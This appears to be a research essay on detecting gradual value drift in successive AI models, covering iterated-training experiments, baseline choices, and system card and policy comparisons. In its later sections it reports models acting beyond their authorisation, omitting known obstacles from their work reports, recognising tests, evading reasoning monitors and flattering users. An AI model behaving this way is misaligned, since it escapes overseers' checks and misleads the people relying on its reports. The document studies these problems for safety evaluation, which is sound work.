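The 15-point criterion for amplification compares each cycle from the fourth onward with the seeded model. A different baseline would give different results. In the table, the initial model scores 2 out of 100 for hopelessness, which is roughly what Qwen3-4B scored. The other figures are invented. The seeded model scores 40, and the score then changes by equal steps over six cycles.

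| Outcome | Final score | Against previous cycle | Against seeded model | Against initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait persists | 40 | 0 | 0 | +38 |
| Trait fades | 4 | −6 | −36 | +2 |
| Trait rises slowly | 52 | +2 | +12 | +50 |
| Trait rises quickly | 88 | +8 | +48 | +86 |

Only the last row meets the criterion, even though the slow rise would add 40 points over 20 cycles. A drift of 0.3 points per cycle would take 50 cycles to reach 15 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence that large amplification is rare under imitation, but they can't rule out the slow drift in the running example.

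The measurements are also noisy. Each score is the average of GPT-4o-mini's ratings on only 12 prompts. If scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 15-point difference is less than two standard errors. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this noise, but taking the highest of several cycles makes false positives more likely. Noise could therefore explain some of the 12 amplified document runs.

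Fading is reassuring here because the implanted traits were mostly bad. Roe and colleagues point out that imitation is lossy, which should apply to good traits too. If the implanted trait had been a reliable habit of refusing harmful requests, the second row would show the loss a developer fears.

### Preference training that continues from the last checkpoint

The preference experiments simulated a company that keeps updating a model while its users prefer the newest model's answers. In each cycle, the latest checkpoint generated the preferred answers and the initial model generated the rejected ones. Training then continued from the latest checkpoint.

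This reliably amplified some traits in Qwen3-4B. In the main experiment, superstitious optimism grew in every run that used at least 80 preference pairs per cycle, and it became extreme in some runs. The mystical tone grew strongly and cynicism moderately, but misalignment hardly changed. Scores in the early cycles stayed close to the initial model's, so a developer who tested only those cycles would have seen little to worry about.

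When Roe and colleagues restarted every cycle from the initial model, the amplification almost vanished. They saw it only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

Carrying the weights over from one cycle to the next wasn't enough by itself to make drift accumulate. In document training without restarts, Qwen3-4B showed no significant amplification. In chat training for hopelessness, starting from the previous checkpoint slightly changed which runs amplified but left the overall pattern the same.

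Drift also depends on how the preference pairs are chosen. If the latest model's answers are preferred over the initial model's, training rewards distance from the initial model in whichever direction the model has already moved, so it is hard to tell how much drift would occur if the preferences did not depend on a model's age.

A simple calculation shows how the two ingredients work together. Let d(j) be the distance from the initial model after cycle j, measured along the trait. Suppose that one cycle moves the model by a fraction c of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If training continues from the last checkpoint, then

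d(j) = d(j−1) + c · d(j−1) = (1 + c) · d(j−1).

If training restarts from the initial model, the first term disappears and

d(j) = c · d(j−1).

With c = 0.5 and the same kind of preference pairs in both cases, five cycles multiply the original distance by 7.6 if training continues but shrink it to 3% if training restarts. Real training won't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation reproduces the pattern in the experiments.

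Roe and colleagues partly addressed the problem by taking the rejected answers from the model two cycles back. Superstitious optimism still grew reliably, so the growth doesn't require rejected answers from the initial model. But the preferred answers were still newer than the rejected ones, which pushes the model further in the direction of its last step. A cleaner test would include preferences that favour neither newer nor older answers.

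Real users wouldn't always prefer the newer answer either. If they preferred it 55% of the time, the opposing choices would cancel all but about a tenth of the push. With c = 0.5, the distance would then grow by 5% per cycle. That would be hard to notice from one cycle to the next, but after 20 cycles the distance would be 2.7 times as large.

The restart experiment also changed two things besides the starting weights. It fixed the DPO penalty's reference at the initial model instead of resetting it every cycle, and it gave each restarted model only one cycle of preference training, while a model that continued for six cycles received all six. Roe and colleagues tried 600 pairs per restarted cycle, as many as in five cycles of 120, and found at most a slight rise. This suggests that the amount of training isn't the main explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting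 weights from that of the penalty.

The proposed remedy is to limit how many preference cycles build on consecutive checkpoints. A developer who does this loses any useful skills the discarded weights had gained, unless the model can relearn them from the new training data.

Amplification often damaged the text as well. Under chat training, the most superstitious model eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis, which would be a failure under any reasonable specification. The damage was less obvious under preference training, where sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle but the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high. This shortening could go unnoticed under a specification that covered only the content of answers.

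### Slow drift without preferences

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studied a simpler loop in eight small models. Each model continued 4,200 opening phrases from Wikipedia, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and Liu and Han fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured the variety and predictability of the text, both of which can change while a model's values stay the same.

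In these experiments, the fastest deterioration came from how the text-generation software used its random seed, the number that determines its supposedly random choices. If all requests share one seed, and every generation of models reuses it, those choices keep favouring the same words. Training then makes those words more likely, and the next generation favours them even more.

In one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when all requests used the same seed. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed at 0.999. A developer who fixes the seed to make data generation reproducible could therefore cause steady drift by accident.

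The seed also affects the measurement. Liu and Han used the final weights of the damaged series to generate text with separate seeds. Variety recovered to 0.82, although 46% of the texts still contained the phrase that had become dominant. An evaluator who used a shared seed for one checkpoint and separate seeds for another would misjudge how far the weights had moved.

Even with independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it) had risen by a third in the smallest case and had about doubled in the largest. The other three models became incoherent. One produced strings of brackets and punctuation, but its variety score stayed high because no two texts were the same. Comparing variety scores with any of the three baselines would not have revealed the collapse.

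For StableLM-2-1.6B, Liu and Han also compared continuing from the previous model with restarting from the original. The two versions matched after three generations, and the continued one stayed level up to the fifth. This fits the finding that continued document training didn't amplify traits. Carrying weights forward may do little harm unless the training signal keeps pushing in one direction. But the comparison used only one small model, and most conditions in the study had a single run.

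Skills can level off too. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own answers after an automatic checker had verified them. The model's best achievable score rose in both rounds, but the second gain was about a quarter the size of the first on easier problems and just over half the size on harder ones. Gains shrank in all four independent training runs. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains would end, and values might behave differently because they have no automatic checker.

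The quality of the baseline affects such results. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares self-trained models with a pooled baseline of 1,408 answers per problem, taken from 11 evaluations of the original model. This large sample makes it less likely that a problem the original model could occasionally solve will be mistaken for a new skill. Among problems the original model rarely or never solved, self-training produced significant gains on at most two per run, compared with eight to eleven for training with an outside teacher. Studies of value drift should measure the anchor model's values just as carefully.

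### Which stage a measurement starts from

Bhatia and colleagues tracked how fine-tuning and then preference training changed the opinions that models expressed. They measured drift as the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints. This measure works for any two checkpoints, but they compared the start of each stage with its end, so the baseline stays fixed within a stage and resets when the next one begins.

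One study fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two common datasets, either WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions). On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models seem to have picked up the opinions in their data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

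Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly sets a model's values and that preference training on standard datasets rarely changes them. But some of the changes they call small are fairly large. Preference training with SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, while fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset shifted the model's stance on immigration by 15 points.

The starting checkpoint can even reverse the direction of the change. On immigration, SimPO lowered the neutral share by 17 points. If this was the same model that had gained 38 points from WildChat, as seems likely, then:

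- from the base model to the fine-tuned model, neutral answers rose by 38 points;
- from the fine-tuned model to the final model, they fell by 17 points;
- from the base model to the final model, they rose by 21 points.

The right measure of drift depends on whether the question is what preference training did (the second figure) or how post-training as a whole changed the model (the third).

Preference training had a larger effect when the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides. In standard datasets, the two usually take similar positions and differ more in style, so Bhatia and colleagues wrote opposing pairs for 9,453 prompts. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15.

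PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises distance from the fine-tuned model, moved support by no more than 2 points in either direction. A weaker penalty allowed more change. This fits the idea that a fixed reference limits drift, but the experiment covered only one stage, so it can't show what would happen if a developer reset the reference 20 times.

### The rise and fall of Olmo's safety values

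A second case comes from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested it after each of five stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on reasoning, fine-tuning on instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each of the test's 43,960 questions forced a choice between two of 265 values.

A judge decided which value each answer favoured, and the researchers combined the results in a Bradley–Terry model, much like a chess rating. If values i and j have scores b(i) and b(j), the probability that i wins is

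exp(b(i)) / [exp(b(i)) + exp(b(j))].

Values related to safety rose during instruction fine-tuning and then fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports the same rise and fall for the same model.

The final model puts less weight on safety than the model before DPO, but in a comparison with the base model, the earlier rise offsets at least part of this fall. An evaluator who kept only the first and last checkpoints could therefore miss that safety had once been higher, much as an anchor comparison misses a slow return to the starting level. Comparing each stage with the one before reveals the loss here because it came in one large step.

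Bradley–Terry scores show only how values rank within a model, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Safety can therefore fall in the ranking because other values have become stronger. The values also tended to move together with the model's general willingness to refuse, so the 265 scores are not independent pieces of evidence.

Another result shows that comparing answers within the training data can mislead. The researchers applied DPO to the fine-tuned Olmo using a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, but training on it made the model less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the rejected ones were so poor that the preferred answers were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written without the extra training.

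### Harmlessly retrained controls

The twin that Kaplan trained on correct advice serves as a control, which separates the effect of harmful data from that of training the model again. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched on:

| Behaviour | Untouched model | Trained on correct advice | Trained on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
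| Declined unneeded resources or access | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |

For refusals, the total change splits into two parts:

harmful − untouched = (harmful − control) + (control − untouched)

−24.8 = −16.3 + (−8.5).

The −16.3 estimates the effect of the harmful content, and the −8.5 estimates the effect of training on correct advice. With only 35 requests, the −8.5 was within the noise, but the corresponding drop with reasoning off was 31 points, which is much harder to attribute to noise. For the second behaviour, the control barely differed from the untouched model, so nearly all the change came from the harmful content.

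Developers can compare the trained model with the control to find out whether the data caused the change, and with the untouched model to measure how different the model they are about to release is. If the released model helps a user commit a crime, the harm is the same even if harmless training would also have weakened its refusals.

Over many rounds, the difference could become large. Suppose any round of training, even on harmless data, lowers the refusal rate by 0.3 points. In each round, the developer trains a control from the same checkpoint and finds that it has the same refusal rate as the new model. After 20 rounds, all 20 comparisons show no difference, but the refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 84%. The controls correctly show that the choice of data didn't cause the drop, but only a comparison with M(0) or the specification reveals the drop itself.

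The untouched model can also be a misleading baseline when the measurement responds to harmless changes. Kaplan measured signals inside Qwen that other researchers had linked to power-seeking. Training a control model on correct advice shifted these signals about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, yet the control didn't behave more selfishly. For such internal measurements, a control helps separate a harmful shift from the ordinary effects of training.

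### Testing a model against itself

In Kaplan's null test, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on the questions about resources and access, although the true difference was zero. A developer can use such a test with any baseline to check that the stated margins of error are realistic.

The null test covers only part of the noise in a comparison between checkpoints. The untouched model's score also varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions. Training the same model twice on the same data can also give different results, so Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with new random seeds, and the results agreed within their margins of error. Over many rounds, though, small differences between training runs could add up to the random drift described earlier.

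At best, the resource questions had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable change was roughly 6.5 to 11 points. If a model drifted 0.3 points per round, it would take about ten rounds to drift 3 points and 37 to drift 11. Kaplan ran only one round, so the experiment shows how well this test can detect drift but not whether drift accumulates.

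### One sequence, three baselines

None of these studies measured the same series of drifting models against all three baselines: the previous checkpoint, the anchor model and a written specification. Roe and colleagues came closest. They scored every cycle and plotted the preference runs against the initial model's score, so subtracting scores gives the first two comparisons. But they had no specification, and their 12 prompts per trait would be too few to detect small changes from one cycle to the next.

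Liu and Han repeated the training but didn't measure values. Bhatia and colleagues and the Olmo researchers measured values, but only over a single pass through post-training. *SAHOO* ran up to 20 cycles without changing the model's weights. None of these experiments selected models with the same imperfect test round after round, the situation the Alignment Drift Hypothesis describes.

A suitable experiment would train two series of models from the same starting point. The preference data would slightly favour compliance with harmful requests in one series and favour neither compliance nor refusal in the other. The researchers would give every checkpoint the same 1,000 requests and apply all three comparisons. The biased series would show how soon each comparison detects the drift, and the neutral series would show how often each comparison raises a false alarm.

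One pair of series wouldn't be enough, because chance could determine which comparison detected drift first. Twenty pairs, with 20 rounds per series, would produce 800 checkpoints. Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models, so an experiment of this size is feasible with small models.

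## Baselines used for deployed models and in developers' policies

Commercial models go through far more post-training than the models in these experiments, and outsiders see only the versions that a company releases. Outsiders can use only the old models, or old answers, that they can still obtain as baselines. Developers can rerun any checkpoint they have kept, and their published safety results show which earlier models they compare against.

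### Observations from outside

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, as Kaplan recounts, found large changes on several tasks. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. They also checked how often the same version disagreed with itself when asked again, which was 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another and gives a rough idea of the noise.

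Their baseline was the previous version, only three months older. Comparing against it was enough to detect changes this large, but would probably have missed a small loss at each update. The comparison also couldn't show whether 5% was better than 21%, because that depends on which questions the model ought to answer, and OpenAI didn't publish a Model Spec until 2024.

According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across the released versions of 14 models. The baseline is an earlier version of the same model, and a long enough series allows comparison with the first version as well as the previous one. This method would still miss a change that appeared and then reversed between two releases. Kaplan also notes that neither Naser nor Chen and colleagues state how small a change their tests could detect, so a result of "no change" from either would be hard to interpret.

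In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They ran five trust-related benchmarks on each model, using three prompt templates per benchmark, for a total of 180 evaluations with 200 scored items each. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what noise alone would produce.

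The comparison with noise was essential because the average used the sizes of the changes and ignored their direction. At a score of 90%, two independent measurements of an unchanged model on 200 items each would differ by about 2.4 points on average. Such an average also doesn't show whether drift is steady or reverses, but anyone who kept the weights of these open models can check by comparing the third generation with the first.

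### ChatGPT-5, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of psychosis, mania or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

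They ran these conversations through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that had tested the same two endpoints in mid-August. The comparison used the 14 opening prompts that the two projects shared. For ChatGPT-5, both tests used gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI can point at an updated model.

In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, it showed more good behaviour than bad, by a similar margin. GPT-4o's scores were roughly the same in both months, which makes the result much more convincing, because a change in the judge or the simulated user should have moved GPT-4o's scores too.

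Kirgis and colleagues used a single earlier measurement of the same product as their baseline. Two measurements can't show whether the behaviour changed in one update or several, and if the model had got worse in September and recovered by October, they would have missed it. With 14 conversations, they could also have missed fairly large changes. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5's average score for escalation (raising the emotional tone) was 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. With that much variation, the averages from two independent tests of 14 conversations would need to differ by about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so even a doubling of escalation might go undetected.

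Kirgis and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o. In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour, so ChatGPT-5 was a clear improvement. But ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, which would fall far short of a rule that models shouldn't flatter their users.

Measured behaviour also depends on the interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI's documentation presents the two as the same model. An evaluator therefore has to test the baseline and the current model through the same interface.

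### When the old model changes or disappears

Users can expect updates to a model whose name ends in "latest". A dated name is supposed to identify one fixed version, but even that may not guarantee a stable baseline. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched off, one component of a pinned checkpoint's moral judgements halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers couldn't tell what had changed in the provider's systems and found no notice of a change.

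They also measured how often models normally repeat their answers. Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. An outsider needs a separate estimate of noise for each model, because a threshold that suits Claude would constantly raise false alarms for the GPT model.

Rerunning M(0) in every test session is less reliable for a customer than for a developer with a copy of the weights, because the customer has to request the model by name and trust the provider to serve the same one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* recommends that anyone combining data from different dates repeat some of the old measurements and report the difference. If M(0) no longer reproduces its old answers, the saved answers are the better baseline.

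Old models can also become unavailable. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) revisits four models from an earlier fairness audit of how signals such as a founder's sex, origin and university affected their answers. Only one, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name. For the other three, outsiders have only saved answers. The follow-up sends the available model the same prompts and tests all nine effects together, then each one separately. A further repeat within five weeks provides a benchmark for how much the model's answers ordinarily change.

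### What OpenAI compares

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its safety tests and known risks. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main alignment result comes from a new test of whether a model goes beyond what it is authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

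OpenAI built this test after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and then ran the older model on it. That is the right way to add a test to a series, because otherwise GPT-6 Astra's 0% failure rate would have no baseline. But the next model can't improve on 0%, and a small increase in failures will be hard to detect. For example, zero failures in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

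In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

By November, the baseline had moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the highlights of the new system card, which compares both new models with GPT-6 Astra:

- On most alignment tests, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.
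- They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- OpenAI saw their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) get worse, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.
- In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time while the challenges get harder. He also thinks GPT-6 Astra was already rather misaligned, in which case matching it is no great achievement.

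The result on test recognition gives his argument some support. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, its score is inflated more than GPT-6 Astra's, and there could be a real decline even if the scores are equal. This is only a possibility, since recognising a test doesn't always affect behaviour.

Small losses can add up when several successive models are each judged to do "about as well" as the one before, so comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol requires scores for both on the same test.

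### Do OpenAI's tests stay the same?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections called "Respecting Auto-Review" and "Respecting Warnings". Both titles reappear in OpenAI's 7 October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and in its 26 October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The tests in these sections are good candidates for a longer record of drift.

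Other tests change between documents. The original card has a "Coding Deception" test. The 7 October update replaces it with "Blocker Deception", which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A test in which the model can exploit a honeypot, a deliberately planted temptation, appears in the September card and the GPT-6.1 Terra addendum but not in the update between them.

OpenAI also revised the September card after six days. According to the change log, OpenAI renamed and substantively changed the section on how models reason about their graders and overseers. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

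A reader can't measure drift from GPT-6 Astra's "Coding Deception" score to GPT-6.2 Astra's "Blocker Deception" score unless the two tests are the same under different names. Developers have good reasons to change tests, because old ones become too easy and a model may have learned to recognise them. The simplest solution would be for developers to keep a small set of old tests in every card, even after the models do well on them, and to run a few old models on every new test.

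### A decline caught before release

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the value of comparing models under the same conditions. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes four rounds of exchange with OpenAI over less than three weeks. SecureBio tested several variants built on the same checkpoint. Some had OpenAI's full safeguards, while another had the separate biological classifiers switched off, so the only safeguard left was the model's own refusal of dangerous requests.

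An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused them in the equivalent test. An evaluator who looked only at the finished product would have missed this change, because GPT-6.2 Astra refused every such request with its full safeguards. SecureBio reported the change on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests before releasing the model on 17 November.

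Comparing the model with a recent predecessor worked well here because the loss was large and came in one step. It also required testing the model without the classifiers. If each release had weakened the model's own refusals by a few points, the classifiers could have masked the loss for years from anyone testing the complete system.

### What Anthropic compares

Anthropic's system cards also use recent models for comparison, but not always just the latest one. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, measures gains in ability against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic calls its previous frontier model. Claude Opus 4.8 came later, and then Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. (Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards.)

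The Mythos 5 card reports that in behavioural tests of overall alignment, Anthropic found the new model roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of all earlier Claude models.

| Comparison for Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| With Opus 4.8, a recent predecessor | About the same |
| With Mythos Preview, the best earlier model | Slightly worse |
| With all other earlier Claude models | Better |

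The launch announcement is less complete. In it, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but doesn't mention that Mythos Preview had done slightly better. The description is accurate, but a reader of the announcement alone would conclude that alignment had held steady, while the card shows that it hadn't quite returned to its earlier peak.

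The gap to Mythos Preview is small and could be partly noise or luck, which a verbal ranking can't settle.

The same card reports that Mythos 5 responded worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the instructions that its own chat application gives the model, and planned to address it in training for later releases. Until then, the weakness remains in the weights, and customers who use the model with their own instructions don't get the fix. If the next card's only baseline were Mythos 5 without the new instructions, the card could report a return to the old level as progress.

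### Anthropic's rule for accumulated change

Developers have thought more systematically about baselines for dangerous capabilities than for values. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company must reassess its models' risks. The rules have to account for cumulative change, because several modest improvements can add up to a model that needs stronger safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a new evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with efficiency gains in the training methods. Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and said the extra time had improved them.

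The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model could pass its evaluation, grow fourfold before the next one, and still be below the dangerous level. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. A drift budget with a margin for measurement error would have the same problem if nobody knew how large the error was.

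In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed when the company had to do a comprehensive assessment of a model. It now required one if the model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated since that assessment.

If each release has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, a comparison with the previous release would never reach the factor of four that triggers a new assessment. The third release after the last assessed model, however, has 1.6³ ≈ 4.1 times that model's effective compute, so a comparison with that model does trigger one. The six-month limit covers changes that effective compute might miss, such as many small rounds of post-training.

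After each assessment, the newly assessed model becomes the reference, which is used only to determine when to test again. Resetting the reference is much safer here than in a drift budget, because each assessment compares the model with fixed capability thresholds rather than with the previous reference.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic now compares a new model's capabilities with those of the models in the last Risk Report to decide whether it needs to update its risk analysis before the next report. The comparison therefore includes the combined change from several small releases between reports. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and remained the latest version at the start of July, refined the approach to these additional updates.

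Anthropic has used a fixed baseline too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The policy's threshold for AI research is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with its pace from 2018 to 2024. A gradual doubling would still meet this threshold, but it might not if Anthropic measured each year against the one before.

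All of these triggers concern a model's capabilities, and none measures a change in its values. A model's refusal rate could fall by 6 points with no gain in capability, and neither the fourfold limit nor the comparison with the last Risk Report would detect the change. The old six-month rule might have led to an assessment at about the right time, but that assessment would have been designed to look for dangerous capabilities. The resulting reports can still discuss values. The sabotage reports, for example, directly address models that pursue misaligned goals, but Anthropic's promise to write them depends on capability.

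A developer could easily write a similar rule for values. In the running example, it could promise a full review whenever the refusal rate falls 3 points below that of the last fully reviewed model, or after six months in any case. Each review would then have to check the model against a fixed limit, such as M(0)'s refusal rate minus 5 points. Without that check, the developer would have copied only the moving baseline from Anthropic's rule and not its fixed limit.

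### Reference models in the EU's code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also uses comparisons between models. It asks developers who sign the code to have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is similar to a reference model that has already been shown to comply with the Code. An older model doesn't qualify as the reference just because it was on sale and caused no known harm. Similarity depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. The only other exemption is for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

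*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model at the same time, such as Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it doesn't have to show from scratch that each of them is safe. Both smaller models are then one step away from Opus, the reference, so small differences can't build up.

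This makes good sense for capabilities, because a smaller model is usually less able to help with a dangerous project. It makes less sense for values, because the smaller model might be easier to talk out of a refusal, and a benchmark of scientific knowledge wouldn't detect that.

Drift can accumulate when a company uses the exemption for successive releases. Suppose model A complies after a full assessment by outsiders, and the company then skips the outside evaluation for model B by showing that B is similarly safe to A. If B counts as compliant because it met all the Code's other requirements, it can serve as the reference for C, and C can serve as the reference for D. The series could then drift much as medical devices do through predicate creep.

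If only an externally evaluated model can serve as a reference, C and D must both match A. A would then be the fixed baseline for every exempted model, like version zero in the American rule for medical devices.
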